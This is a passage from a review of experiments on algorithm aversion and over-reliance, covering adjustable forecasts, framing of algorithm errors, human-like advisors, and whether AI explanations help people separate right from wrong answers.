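| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model's forecast as a guide, any change allowed | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People picked these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in skill. Taken at face value, the small changes added no error, the unlimited ones added about 2 percentiles, and forecasting without the model added about 6. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend this trade-off, in which an organization accepts slightly worse forecasts from the model so that many more people will use it.

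The benefit of letting people adjust a model's forecasts depends on the model being more accurate than they are. If the right to adjust by up to 10 percentiles raises use of the model from 47% to 71%, and each person who switches to it saves 6.6 percentiles of error, the average error falls by about 1.6 percentiles. If the model were instead 6.6 percentiles worse than its users, the same increase in use would raise the average error by about 1.6 percentiles. The limit on adjustments, which keeps people from making a good forecast much worse, would also keep them from fully correcting a bad one. If a forecast is 40 percentiles too high, someone who can move it by only 10 has to leave it at least 30 too high.

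Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people may refuse to use algorithms far less accurate than those in their studies. They also note that tightly limiting adjustments may not be worthwhile when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't. Either could well be true, but they didn't test these possibilities.

### Other tests of adjustable forecasts

Other researchers have mostly found the same effect. Gubaydullina and colleagues had 157 German students forecast a share price that depended on four known influences and some random noise. A forecasting computer made the best possible use of the same information, so the students had no good reason to expect to beat it. Of the students who could not change the computer's forecasts, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% of those who could change them by up to €5. Another group could decide how heavily the computer weighed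 market sentiment, one of the four influences, and 58% of them chose to use it. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that letting people influence an algorithm's input reduces aversion less effectively than letting them influence its output.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the effect of adjustable output when they tried to replicate it on two online platforms, and they highlight problems in reproducing it. People were more willing to use a model if they could choose the algorithm that trained it, but not if they could choose its inputs. Letting them both choose the training algorithm and adjust the output worked no better than either alone.

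In a 2025 replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would still want control once they understood the model. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Demand averaged 190 bikes, and the researchers told participants that the model was off by 80 on average. Some participants could not change the model's predictions, some could change them by up to 50 bikes and some could enter any number. About half of each group also saw charts of how each factor affected the predictions.

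Of the people who could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. The charts made little difference to this choice, with 63.9% choosing the model when they saw the charts and 60.2% when they did not (p = 0.72). People who saw the charts had slightly smaller errors (108.8 bikes compared with 115.9), but the difference could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect that small. The charts showed how the model worked in general, which may not have helped people judge individual predictions.

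Average error was 128.3 bikes for people who could not change the model's predictions, 109.5 for those who could change them by up to 50 and 100.0 for those who could enter any number. The last two figures don't differ significantly. Everyone who could enter any number saw the model's predictions, but people in the other two groups saw them only if they chose to use the model. Showing everyone a good model's predictions helps even people who would have refused to use it. If the model were poor, showing its predictions to everyone would expose them all to bad numbers, including people who would have been right to refuse.

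In this experiment 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people could find and correct the model's shortcomings, which would require some ability to tell good predictions from bad ones. But 165 people could both see the predictions and change them, so at most 41% of them beat the model. Someone who nudged each prediction up or down by a few bikes at random would beat it nearly half the time, so people could have achieved this rate without any such ability.

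### A good and a poor stock-price algorithm

Tse and colleagues came closest to testing adjustable forecasts from a poor algorithm. Their 288 participants, students at Osaka University, looked at charts showing a year of prices for unnamed American shares and forecast each share's price 30 days ahead. After ten charts, they saw the same ten again with an algorithm's forecast for each and submitted a final forecast. Everyone did this twice with different charts. In the "choose one" task, they had to submit either their own first forecast or the algorithm's, while in the "free entry" task they could submit any number.

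The researchers told about half of the participants that the algorithm's average error was 4.9%, and the rest that it was 18.4%. People's own errors averaged about 8%, so one algorithm was more accurate than they were and the other was less accurate. Some participants started straight away. Others first practised on ten charts and then learned how large their errors were. A third group did the same but also saw the algorithm's errors on those charts.

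The table gives the mean shift rates towards the algorithm's forecasts.

| | Choose one: good | Choose one: poor | Free entry: good | Free entry: poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.624 | 0.476 | 0.515 | 0.469 |
| Practice, own errors shown | 0.481 | 0.198 | 0.435 | 0.171 |
| Practice, both sets of errors shown | 0.552 | 0.277 | 0.482 | 0.168 |

Without practice, people who could enter any number moved about halfway to the algorithm's forecast, whether the algorithm was good or poor. The difference of 0.046 between the two groups is not statistically significant, but with about 50 people in each, the study could have missed a modest real difference. Participants knew the algorithm's error but not their own, and the poor algorithm's error of 18.4% may seem tolerable to someone who has never tried to forecast a share price. Those with the poor algorithm rated their own forecasts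 as slightly less accurate than the algorithm's, much as those with the good one did.

With free entry, practice that showed people their own errors reduced the shift towards the poor algorithm from 0.469 to 0.171. The shift towards the good algorithm fell from 0.515 to 0.435, which could be chance. The gap between the two shifts grew by 0.218, so practice improved people's discernment between the algorithms and counts as a quality-sensitive intervention. It seems to have worked here because people had lacked knowledge of their own ability, though other experiments on stated accuracy also bear on the explanation.

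In the "choose one" task, however, practice also reduced reliance on the good algorithm, from 0.624 to 0.481, even though people had just learned that their own errors averaged 8.3% and the algorithm's 4.9%. Tse and colleagues infer that people without practice had expected their own errors to average more than 8%. People who practiced learned how they compared with the algorithm, but they also became more confident in themselves. With the good algorithm, their final forecasts were still not significantly worse than those of people who had not practiced.

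People still relied too much on the poor algorithm, and every group would have done better to ignore it. In the "choose one" task, the average error rose between first and final forecasts from 8.2% to 10.3% for those without practice, from 6.6% to 7.8% for those who had seen their own errors in practice, and from 7.1% to 8.0% for those who had also seen the algorithm's. With free entry, final forecasts were also significantly worse than first ones.

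The practised participants' forecasts got worse even though their average shift rate towards the poor algorithm, 0.171, was close to what would be best if their errors and the algorithm's were unrelated and unbiased. Under those conditions, a person with an 8.1% error would do best to move about 0.16 of the way towards an algorithm with an 18.4% error. One likely reason for the worse forecasts is that errors in forecasting share prices are related. When a price jumps for a reason that nobody could have seen in the chart, both forecasts miss in the same direction, and combining them cancels much less of the error. Some participants may also have moved much further than others, which the average doesn't show.

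These results do not show that free entry makes people rely on poor algorithms. Without practice, the shift towards the poor algorithm was almost the same with free entry (0.469) as when people had to choose one forecast (0.476). After practice it was, if anything, slightly lower with free entry. Among people without practice, the gap between the shifts towards the good and poor algorithms was smaller with free entry, but only because they moved less towards the good one. Tse and colleagues avoid testing their hypotheses across the two tasks, because the charts differed as well as the rules.

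Even with identical charts, the comparison would not settle the question, because both tasks leave people in control. In the "choose one" task, people saw both forecasts for every chart and could reject the algorithm's each time, whereas the "can't change" group in the student-score experiments had to commit in advance to all 20 of the model's forecasts. People dislike making that commitment, and the right to adjust relaxes it. Nobody in the share-price experiment had to decide whether to commit to a poor algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether the right to adjust would have persuaded more people to do so. It does show that people who are free to adjust a poor algorithm's forecasts don't adjust them enough, even when they know its error rate and their own.

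Over-reliance of this kind may fade with experience. Participants got no feedback during the main tasks, and Tse and colleagues suggest that with more feedback they might have relied less on the poor algorithm and more on the good one. De Baets and Harvey (2020), in *Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models*, found a similar pattern. Their 161 participants made a forecast, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. Better models influenced the final forecasts more, and people followed the good models more readily as they gained experience. De Baets and Harvey credit the visual records of past performance that participants could consult. So people who are free to adjust an algorithm's answer can still tell good algorithms from poor ones when they can see a track record.

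### Which forecasts people change

A person who supervises a single algorithm needs to know which of its answers to change. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with the student-score task. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova picked recommendations that never differed by more than 2 percentiles and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. In one group, the recommendation automatically became the participant's answer. In the other, the "human in the loop" group, participants could change it by any amount before submitting it.

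Participants chose the algorithm in 66% of cases when they could not change its recommendations, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. This increase is much smaller than the 20 to 40 points in the experiments with adjustable models, but participants here were choosing between two advisors rather than between an advisor and themselves, so they had less reason to resist the algorithm in the first place.

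Using the algorithm more did not improve accuracy here, because the human source was just as accurate, so nothing offset the harm from participants' changes. Average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants could not adjust the recommendations and 18.0 when they could (p = 0.04). Those who could adjust them changed 63% of the recommendations. They also felt more confident in their answers than people who could change nothing (48 versus 41 on a 100-point scale).

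Sele and Chugunova then compared the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which were off by 26 percentiles or more, with the rest. People changed 60% of the least accurate recommendations and 64% of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the first group and 11.3 for the second. The pattern was the same whether the recommendations came from the algorithm or the other person. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail to act as an "emergency brake".

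The evidence that people did worse than chance at finding large errors is weak, though it is easier to believe that they did no better than chance. Everyone saw the same 20 student profiles in the same order, so the quarter with the largest errors is only about five students. A difference of 4 points between those five and the other fifteen could come from something peculiar to their profiles. For instance, people were also less likely to change recommendations that were very high or very low.

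One should also expect this from the task, because the model and the participants worked from the same nine facts. A good model makes its largest errors on students whose facts are misleading, such as one who looks average on paper but scores near the top. Nothing in the profile would alert a person to such an error. Participants also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn where the recommendations tended to go wrong. A radiologist who can see something in a scan that the program missed is better able to correct it.

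The experiment varied only the size of the errors from one case to the next. Both sources were equally accurate overall, and there was no poor algorithm to reject. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how being able to adjust an algorithm's answer affects people's choice between good and poor systems. But it does count against the assumption, common in arguments for human oversight, that people who can correct an algorithm will correct it where it is most wrong.

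People may not recognize when to adjust an algorithm's answer, even when they have information that the algorithm lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's the same weight every time, so they adjusted it too little when their extra information was valuable and too much when it was not. Weighting the predictions this way raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

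Two changes to the task reduced error. Making clear which information the algorithm used cut it by 25%, even though the algorithm's workings stayed hidden, because people could better judge when they had something to add. Teaching people to stop averaging their own estimates with the algorithm's, and to depart from its answer only when they had information it lacked, cut error by 34%. Participants in all of these experiments could already override the algorithm, but they had lacked a way to tell when they should.

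## Telling people why the algorithm errs or that it learns

Besides letting people adjust an algorithm's answers, designers can try to change how people interpret its mistakes. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, presumably because they take the error as a sign of poor quality. To soften that judgment, designers can say, for instance, that the error had an understandable cause or that the algorithm will learn from it. But anyone can make such claims about any algorithm, good or poor.

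### An explanation that excuses the errors

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked university students to say whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with the help of an automated aid. Over three studies, students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they were told why the aid might err. This explanation increased both their trust and their reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

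This is unusually direct evidence that a remedy for aversion can also increase unwarranted reliance on an algorithm. It counts against the hope that people would use the explanation to reject poor aids. But the explanation may still have increased reliance on good aids more than on poor ones.

An explanation might work this way because learning that the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers accounts for its errors whether it makes five in a hundred or fifty. People could also use that fact to look harder at slides with shadows, but only if they treat it as a warning about those slides rather than a general excuse for the aid's errors.

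Research on robots suggests that the most persuasive explanation for a failure isn't necessarily the most accurate one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment by Bai and Chen in which people trusted a robot less after it failed at a navigation task. Attributing the failure to external factors restored trust more than the other explanations did. A manufacturer could give the same explanation for a failure that its own software caused.

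### How much an error should count

Some of what looks like harshness towards algorithms is reasonable, because an error is evidence about an algorithm's quality. Suppose half of all algorithms are right 85% of the time and the other half 55% of the time, and a user doesn't know which kind she has. The poor kind is three times as likely to make an error on any given case (45% against 15%), so one error should lower her estimate of the chance that she has a good algorithm from 50% to 25%. A right answer is only about 1.5 times as likely from the good kind, so it takes two or three right answers to offset one error.

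Suppose she watches 20 cases. The good algorithm makes three errors and the poor one makes nine, which is typical for each. The table shows how confident she should then be that each algorithm is good, and how her confidence changes if she gives errors too much or too little weight.

| Weight given to each error | Confidence that the good algorithm is good | Confidence that the poor algorithm is good |
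|---|---|---|
| Three times the correct weight | 8% | Almost 0% |
| Correct weight | 98% | 1% |
| A third of the correct weight | Over 99% | 82% |
| None | Over 99% | 99% |

A user who gives errors too much weight rejects the good algorithm, so a message that corrects this helps her a lot. Once she weighs errors correctly, a message that makes her discount them further barely helps with the good algorithm, which she already trusts, and leads her to trust the poor one. If she ignores errors altogether, she loses the only evidence that could have warned her about the poor algorithm.

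So it matters whether people read too much into an algorithm's errors, and the evidence is mixed. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people often underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they had expected it to be flawless. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants used a diagnostic aid less efficiently as it became more useful. Both findings suggest that people with good aids need some encouragement to rely on them.

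Other experiments suggest that people respond to errors fairly sensibly. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* tested whether people preferred an AI or a human forecaster after learning of an earlier error. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller, and people didn't abandon the AI when the human had made an error of the same size. The paper describes them as updating "quite rationally" on each forecaster's competence. Telling these people to forgive errors would have interfered with a judgment they were already making well.

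Apparent overreactions can also come from differences between people. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI's recommendations sometimes contradicted participants' strongly held beliefs, and participants probably saw these recommendations as obvious mistakes. After such a recommendation, they changed their beliefs in response to the next one in only 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% in other cases. Most of that gap disappeared after the analysis controlled for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations. The participants who received these apparent mistakes were largely people who seldom changed their minds anyway.

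The best defence of reassurance is that one error is weak evidence against an algorithm that people already have good reason to trust. If nine in ten available algorithms are the good kind, one error lowers the chance of having a good one from 90% to 75%. The algorithm's expected accuracy is then 77.5%, so a user who is right 70% of the time should keep using it. But if only half of the available algorithms are good, the same error lowers expected accuracy to 62.5%, and the user should return to her own judgment until she has more evidence. The defence therefore works when someone else has already tested the algorithm, but not when the user's reactions are themselves the test.

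### Telling people that the algorithm learns

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tried to change the belief that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, they found that stressing an algorithm's ability to learn made people use it more. According to The Living Library, showing this ability clearly increased trust and made people more inclined to prefer algorithms' predictions to humans'. Reich sought such a remedy because of "the growing prevalence of algorithms". Prevalence is a reason for people to get better at judging algorithms, but it isn't by itself a reason to trust them more.

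Greater use alone can't show whether the message's effect depends on how good the algorithm is. To test that, an experimenter would have to make the same claim about an accurate and an inaccurate algorithm, and about one that learns and one that doesn't.

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) let some participants see an algorithm learn. The experiment gave 452 people a forecasting task with a possible bonus and an advisor, either human or algorithmic, that made errors. It also varied whether participants had seen the advisor's past performance and whether that performance improved. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisors they hadn't seen perform. Seeing the algorithm err reduced their reliance on it, but this effect disappeared if the algorithm improved.

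Showing people an improving record is easier to defend than using a label. Recent performance is usually a better guide than older errors, so people had some reason to rely more on the algorithm that improved. But Berger, Adam and colleagues also suggest that developers emphasize an algorithm's ability to learn so that users will tolerate more errors, which a developer can do without showing any record.

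The word "learning" is also ambiguous. *Watch Me Improve* distinguishes systems that learn only before release from systems that keep learning in use. A company could truthfully say that both learn, but only the second kind gives users a reason to expect fewer errors next month.

Telling people that an algorithm learns can mislead them even when it is true. Suppose an algorithm is right 55% of the time and improves by two percentage points a month, while its users are right 70% of the time on their own. The algorithm will take seven and a half months to catch up. If being told that it learns persuades users to follow it more from the first day, and they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, they will make worse decisions until then.

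Experience with an algorithm may limit any over-reliance caused by telling people that it learns. Saying that it learns is a sort of promise, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites studies of robots in which promises, apologies and explanations became less effective as failures accumulated. Trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts to repair it. Some chatbot users also seem to watch how the system performs after an error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' reactions to a chatbot's errors into categories. After the chatbot had made something up, 14% of users expressed a belief that AI can improve, and 20% made their trust conditional on how it performed in future. But in many jobs people don't find out about later errors, so they can't notice that the promise was broken.

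### Human-like and familiar algorithms

Making an algorithm seem more human can also soften people's reactions to its errors, without telling them anything about those errors. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisors was more resilient, especially when uncertainty was greater. When the advisors also made human-like efforts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

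de Visser and colleagues call this resistance "trust resilience", which sounds like a virtue. But the advice really was getting worse, so people had good reason to lose trust, and the human-like presentation seems to have slowed them down. One caveat is that trust in the plain computer may have fallen faster than its reliability did. In that case, a slower decline could have been closer to what the advice deserved.

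The effect may not be robust. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, replicated the design with 60 people, who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. A human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer each recommended answers, and their reliability fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently for different advisors, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. With such a small sample, the study could have missed a modest effect, and people may easily notice advice that is always wrong, however friendly the advisor looks.

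In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated life-or-death decisions and often reversed them when an AI disagreed, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. A general admission of fallibility doesn't stop people from deferring to an AI, though it may have made these participants defer less. Human-like social interaction raised trust modestly, largely regardless of the AI's physical appearance. The AI's advice was random, so any extra reliance on it could not have improved decisions and may have made them worse.

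People also forgive an algorithm more readily if they think of it as the normal way of doing things. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people. In one, an admissions officer or an algorithm had to search a list of 100 students for 30 who had failed to graduate, and missed 16. Some participants read that the college had used an algorithm for ten years, that about 85% of colleges did the same and that colleges depended on these algorithms. Others read the same about human officers.

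Across the two studies, people judged algorithms' errors more harshly than humans' when using humans was the convention. When using algorithms was the convention, the difference shrank or disappeared, and people's recommendations for the future were even biased against humans who had erred. Ten years of use might be weak evidence that an algorithm is good, but being hard for a college to replace is not evidence of that.

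The error in the admissions scenario was also far more informative than a single mistake. The algorithm found 14 of the failing students, while someone who picked 30 names at random would have found nine on average. That is still a poor result for 100 applicants, and a college would want to take it seriously. Because the officer or algorithm missed the same number of students in every condition, the study can't show whether people would forgive a conventional algorithm less if it had missed 25.

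### Saying when the algorithm fails

Warning people about errors in advance can keep their trust steady without asking them to ignore anything. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that malfunctions and takeover requests in highly automated driving temporarily lowered drivers' trust, and that clear information beforehand prevented the drop. If the warning was accurate, it is reasonable for trust to stay steady, because an error people already expected gives them little new information. But drivers who have heard only that malfunctions happen may stay just as calm when they happen far too often, so the warning also needs to include how often to expect them.

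Knowing which cases the algorithm gets wrong helps even more. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) had students identify 96 ships through a simulated periscope. An aid called SAM gave each ship's type and heading. It was always right in clear conditions, half the time in haze and never in fog, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Everyone heard that SAM performed poorly in haze and even worse in fog, especially at long range, and that people did better than SAM in those conditions.

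SAM spoke to some students in a monotone and to others with a rising or falling tone chosen at random. For a third group, a rising tone marked the part of the answer that was wrong. The third group's d′ was 4.54, compared with 2.06 for the monotone group and 2.16 for the random-tone group. For people equally inclined to accept and reject advice, a d′ of 2.06 means accepting about 85% of correct advice and 15% of wrong advice, while a d′ of 4.54 means accepting about 99% and 1%. Whether SAM appeared as a humanoid robot or a camera lens made no difference, but this was a weak test of appearance because students rated the two as equally human-like.

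The useful tone of voice was an unrealistically good cue because it revealed every error. A real system that could detect all its errors could correct them. The other two groups are more instructive. Their d′ was close to the 1.9 or so that someone would get by always accepting SAM's answer in clear conditions, always rejecting it in fog and guessing in haze. The warning about visibility may have helped them reach this level, but Carter and colleagues gave it to everyone, and students also got feedback after each ship, so the experiment can't show how much the warning contributed.

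The students could also have done much better without the voice if the warning had been more specific. "Struggles in haze" was true, but the published success rates imply that in haze SAM was always right at short range and always wrong at long range. If the students had been told this, they could have identified every error from the conditions alone.

Knowing where an algorithm fails helps only if the person can do better there. SAM's users could take over in fog because they could still see the ships. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) calls the line between the cases a decision-maker gets right and those it gets wrong the "error boundary". It cites an earlier experiment in which people and the AI mostly made the same mistakes, which limited the benefit of showing people how confident the AI was.

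Disclosing a weakness can also raise trust largely regardless of how serious the weakness is. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned a target-recognition system's false-alarm rate trusted it more, and equally so whether the rate was high or low. The system was equally reliable overall in both cases, so equal trust may have been correct. Still, a rise in trust after such a disclosure doesn't show that users understood the rate.

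For the camouflage task, a message that reflects the aid's quality might tell people that the aid is wrong on four in ten slides with deep shadow but only one in twenty without, and that they should check the shadowed slides themselves. For an algorithm that learns, the message would give the date of the last update and the error rates on new cases before and after it. These details would look worse for a worse algorithm, whereas "it sometimes confuses shadows with soldiers" and "it learns from its mistakes" would stay the same.

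The message could also include a threshold for too many errors. If an aid is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make nine or more errors in only about one of every 750 runs of 20 cases. A user who knows this can tolerate the second or third error and still report the aid after the ninth.

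## Showing people the algorithm's reasons

Designers can show people the reason for each of an algorithm's answers, such as the words that led it to call a review positive. They offer these explanations to reduce aversion, but also to guard against errors, because someone who sees a bad reason should reject the answer that depends on it. Unlike the general charts in the bike-rental experiment, an explanation of a single answer could in principle help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

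An explanation can overcome algorithm aversion just by being convincing, but it guards against errors only if it is less convincing when the algorithm's answer is wrong. These aims conflict when the reasons given for wrong answers look as good as those given for right ones.

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and that 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong answers come with a convincing explanation. A convincing explanation should then raise a user's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 72%, while an unconvincing one should lower it to 54%. If every answer comes with a convincing explanation, reading one should not change the user's confidence. People who become much more willing to accept an answer after reading such an explanation are giving it too much weight.

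### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in early experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's verdicts and explanations were right 75% of the time, well above people working alone but below the AI's 87%. They would have done better by accepting every verdict, so the explanations could have helped just by making people accept more verdicts.

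Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the test.

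Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For the test, it was a short argument for the AI's answer. Arguments for right answers came from a test preparation book. The researchers wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length, so readers could not tell from the quality of the writing which answers were right.

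People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI working alone, reaching 89% on beer reviews. Those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, and explanations made no significant difference in the other tasks either. But in the beer and law school tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

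Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlighted words did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly by themselves, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. If so, their own skill at the task protected them, rather than the explanations.

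### Fluent explanations for people without expertise

Explanations from language models are a harder test, because the models can write a fluent case for almost any answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, with and without an AI that was right on ten of them and wrong on two. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

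The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The paper gives these changes as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because it describes the overall improvement from 69.7% to 75.8% as 6.1%. The average of the first two columns, weighted by the ten right and two wrong predictions, also roughly matches the last column.

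The kinds of help that most improved people's accuracy when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, people who became less accurate when the AI was wrong must have followed its wrong advice more often. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation made people follow right advice 4.8 points more often and wrong advice 6.5 points more often. It made them more likely to accept the AI's answers but didn't help them tell which were wrong.

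One of the misleading explanations cited the uneven shape, color and border of a harmless but unusual mole that the AI had classified as a melanoma. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely described features that were absent, but they often cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay reader can confirm that a mole looks uneven but may not know how uneven a harmless mole can be.

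Even so, the written explanations were a reasonable choice with this AI if all errors matter equally. For every 1,000 predictions, people would accept about 40 more right ones and 11 more wrong ones with the explanations than with the prediction alone. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would help only if it was right more than about 58% of the time. With an AI that was right 55% of the time, the prediction alone would lower people's accuracy by about 1.8 points, and adding the explanation would lower it by another 0.3. These figures are rough, because the four kinds of help did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The balance also changes if missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

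Making an explanation more persuasive may add little to the effect of having one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. A language model supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

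The neutral explanation significantly increased how often people followed the AI. The mildly persuasive one seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence was weaker (p < 0.09), and the extremely persuasive one did not increase reliance further. Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasion to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. The extra reliance may not have helped because explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

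*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern with a language model that answered questions. Explanations made people agree more often with both its right and wrong answers. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation, only 17.2% of participants' answers were correct, fewer than when it gave none.

Some of the more striking figures are less secure. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when they saw its explanations and 37.5% when they saw its confidence instead. In August 2026 the researchers revised their paper, removing the word "persuasion" and reporting that the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

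### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can improve discernment if it lets people check whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they do this. Its example is a maze in which someone has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. An AI answers yes and draws the path. Searching the maze takes a long time, but a person can quickly follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall.

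In maze experiments published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that easily checked explanations of this kind reduced over-reliance. Such explanations help by making it easier to check the answer than to solve the maze. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of the path would also help, even though the check would be incomplete. The explanations are better at confirming a right answer than at exposing a wrong one. If the line crosses a wall, the AI's reason is bad, but another path may still exist, so its answer could be right.

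A reliable check makes even a poor algorithm useful. Suppose people recognize every right answer from the AI and solve the remaining problems themselves. If the AI's accuracy is *p* and theirs is *h*, then

accuracy = p + (1 − p)·h

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time helping a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they reach 82%. For someone who is right 70% of the time, an AI with 55% accuracy would raise the total to 86.5%, and one with 85% accuracy would raise it to 95.5%. The calculation assumes that the person recognizes when the AI is right and does as well as usual on the cases it gets wrong. If this person could not tell at all when the AI was right, the one with 55% accuracy would make them less accurate.

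Most explanations don't let people verify the algorithm's answer, and whether they do depends on the task as well as the format. Readers can confirm an AI's answer to a factual question if it highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted source. But a highlighted enthusiastic sentence doesn't establish that a review is positive, because the rest of the review may be negative. Small changes to a task can also matter. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to only one doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit.

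Sometimes an explanation reveals a serious mistake, such as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons. An AI can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so someone who rejects the reason may reject a correct answer. Even someone who correctly rejects an answer still has to solve the problem themselves.

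On this account, it doesn't much matter whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. The line drawn through the maze is just as easy to check however the AI found the path. A complete list of a large model's weights would describe its workings accurately, but nobody could use it to check a decision.

The argument risks being circular. Fok and Weld compared about 30 published results and judged that the few clear successes were the ones where explanations allowed checking. They made that judgment after the results were known, so they may have called an explanation checkable because it helped. Later experiments provide a better test when we can say beforehand which answers people were able to check.

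### Facts and matters of opinion

A field experiment on innovation proposals included both kinds of question. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied the first round of a global health competition with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. They had 72 experts and 156 other screeners decide which of 48 proposals should advance. A language model recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria for failure. Screeners worked without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

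Some criteria were factual, so screeners could check the AI's claim against the application, while others called for personal judgment. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds, the rationale didn't significantly change how often screeners followed the recommendation. On the subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. This is roughly what Fok and Weld's argument implies, since a rationale can be more persuasive when readers can't check it. Experts and non-experts reacted alike, perhaps because expertise doesn't provide a definite way to check an opinion.

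Mouse-tracking data give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they had a written rationale. They may have found errors by looking closely, but screeners who already disagreed with the AI may also have looked for grounds to overrule it.

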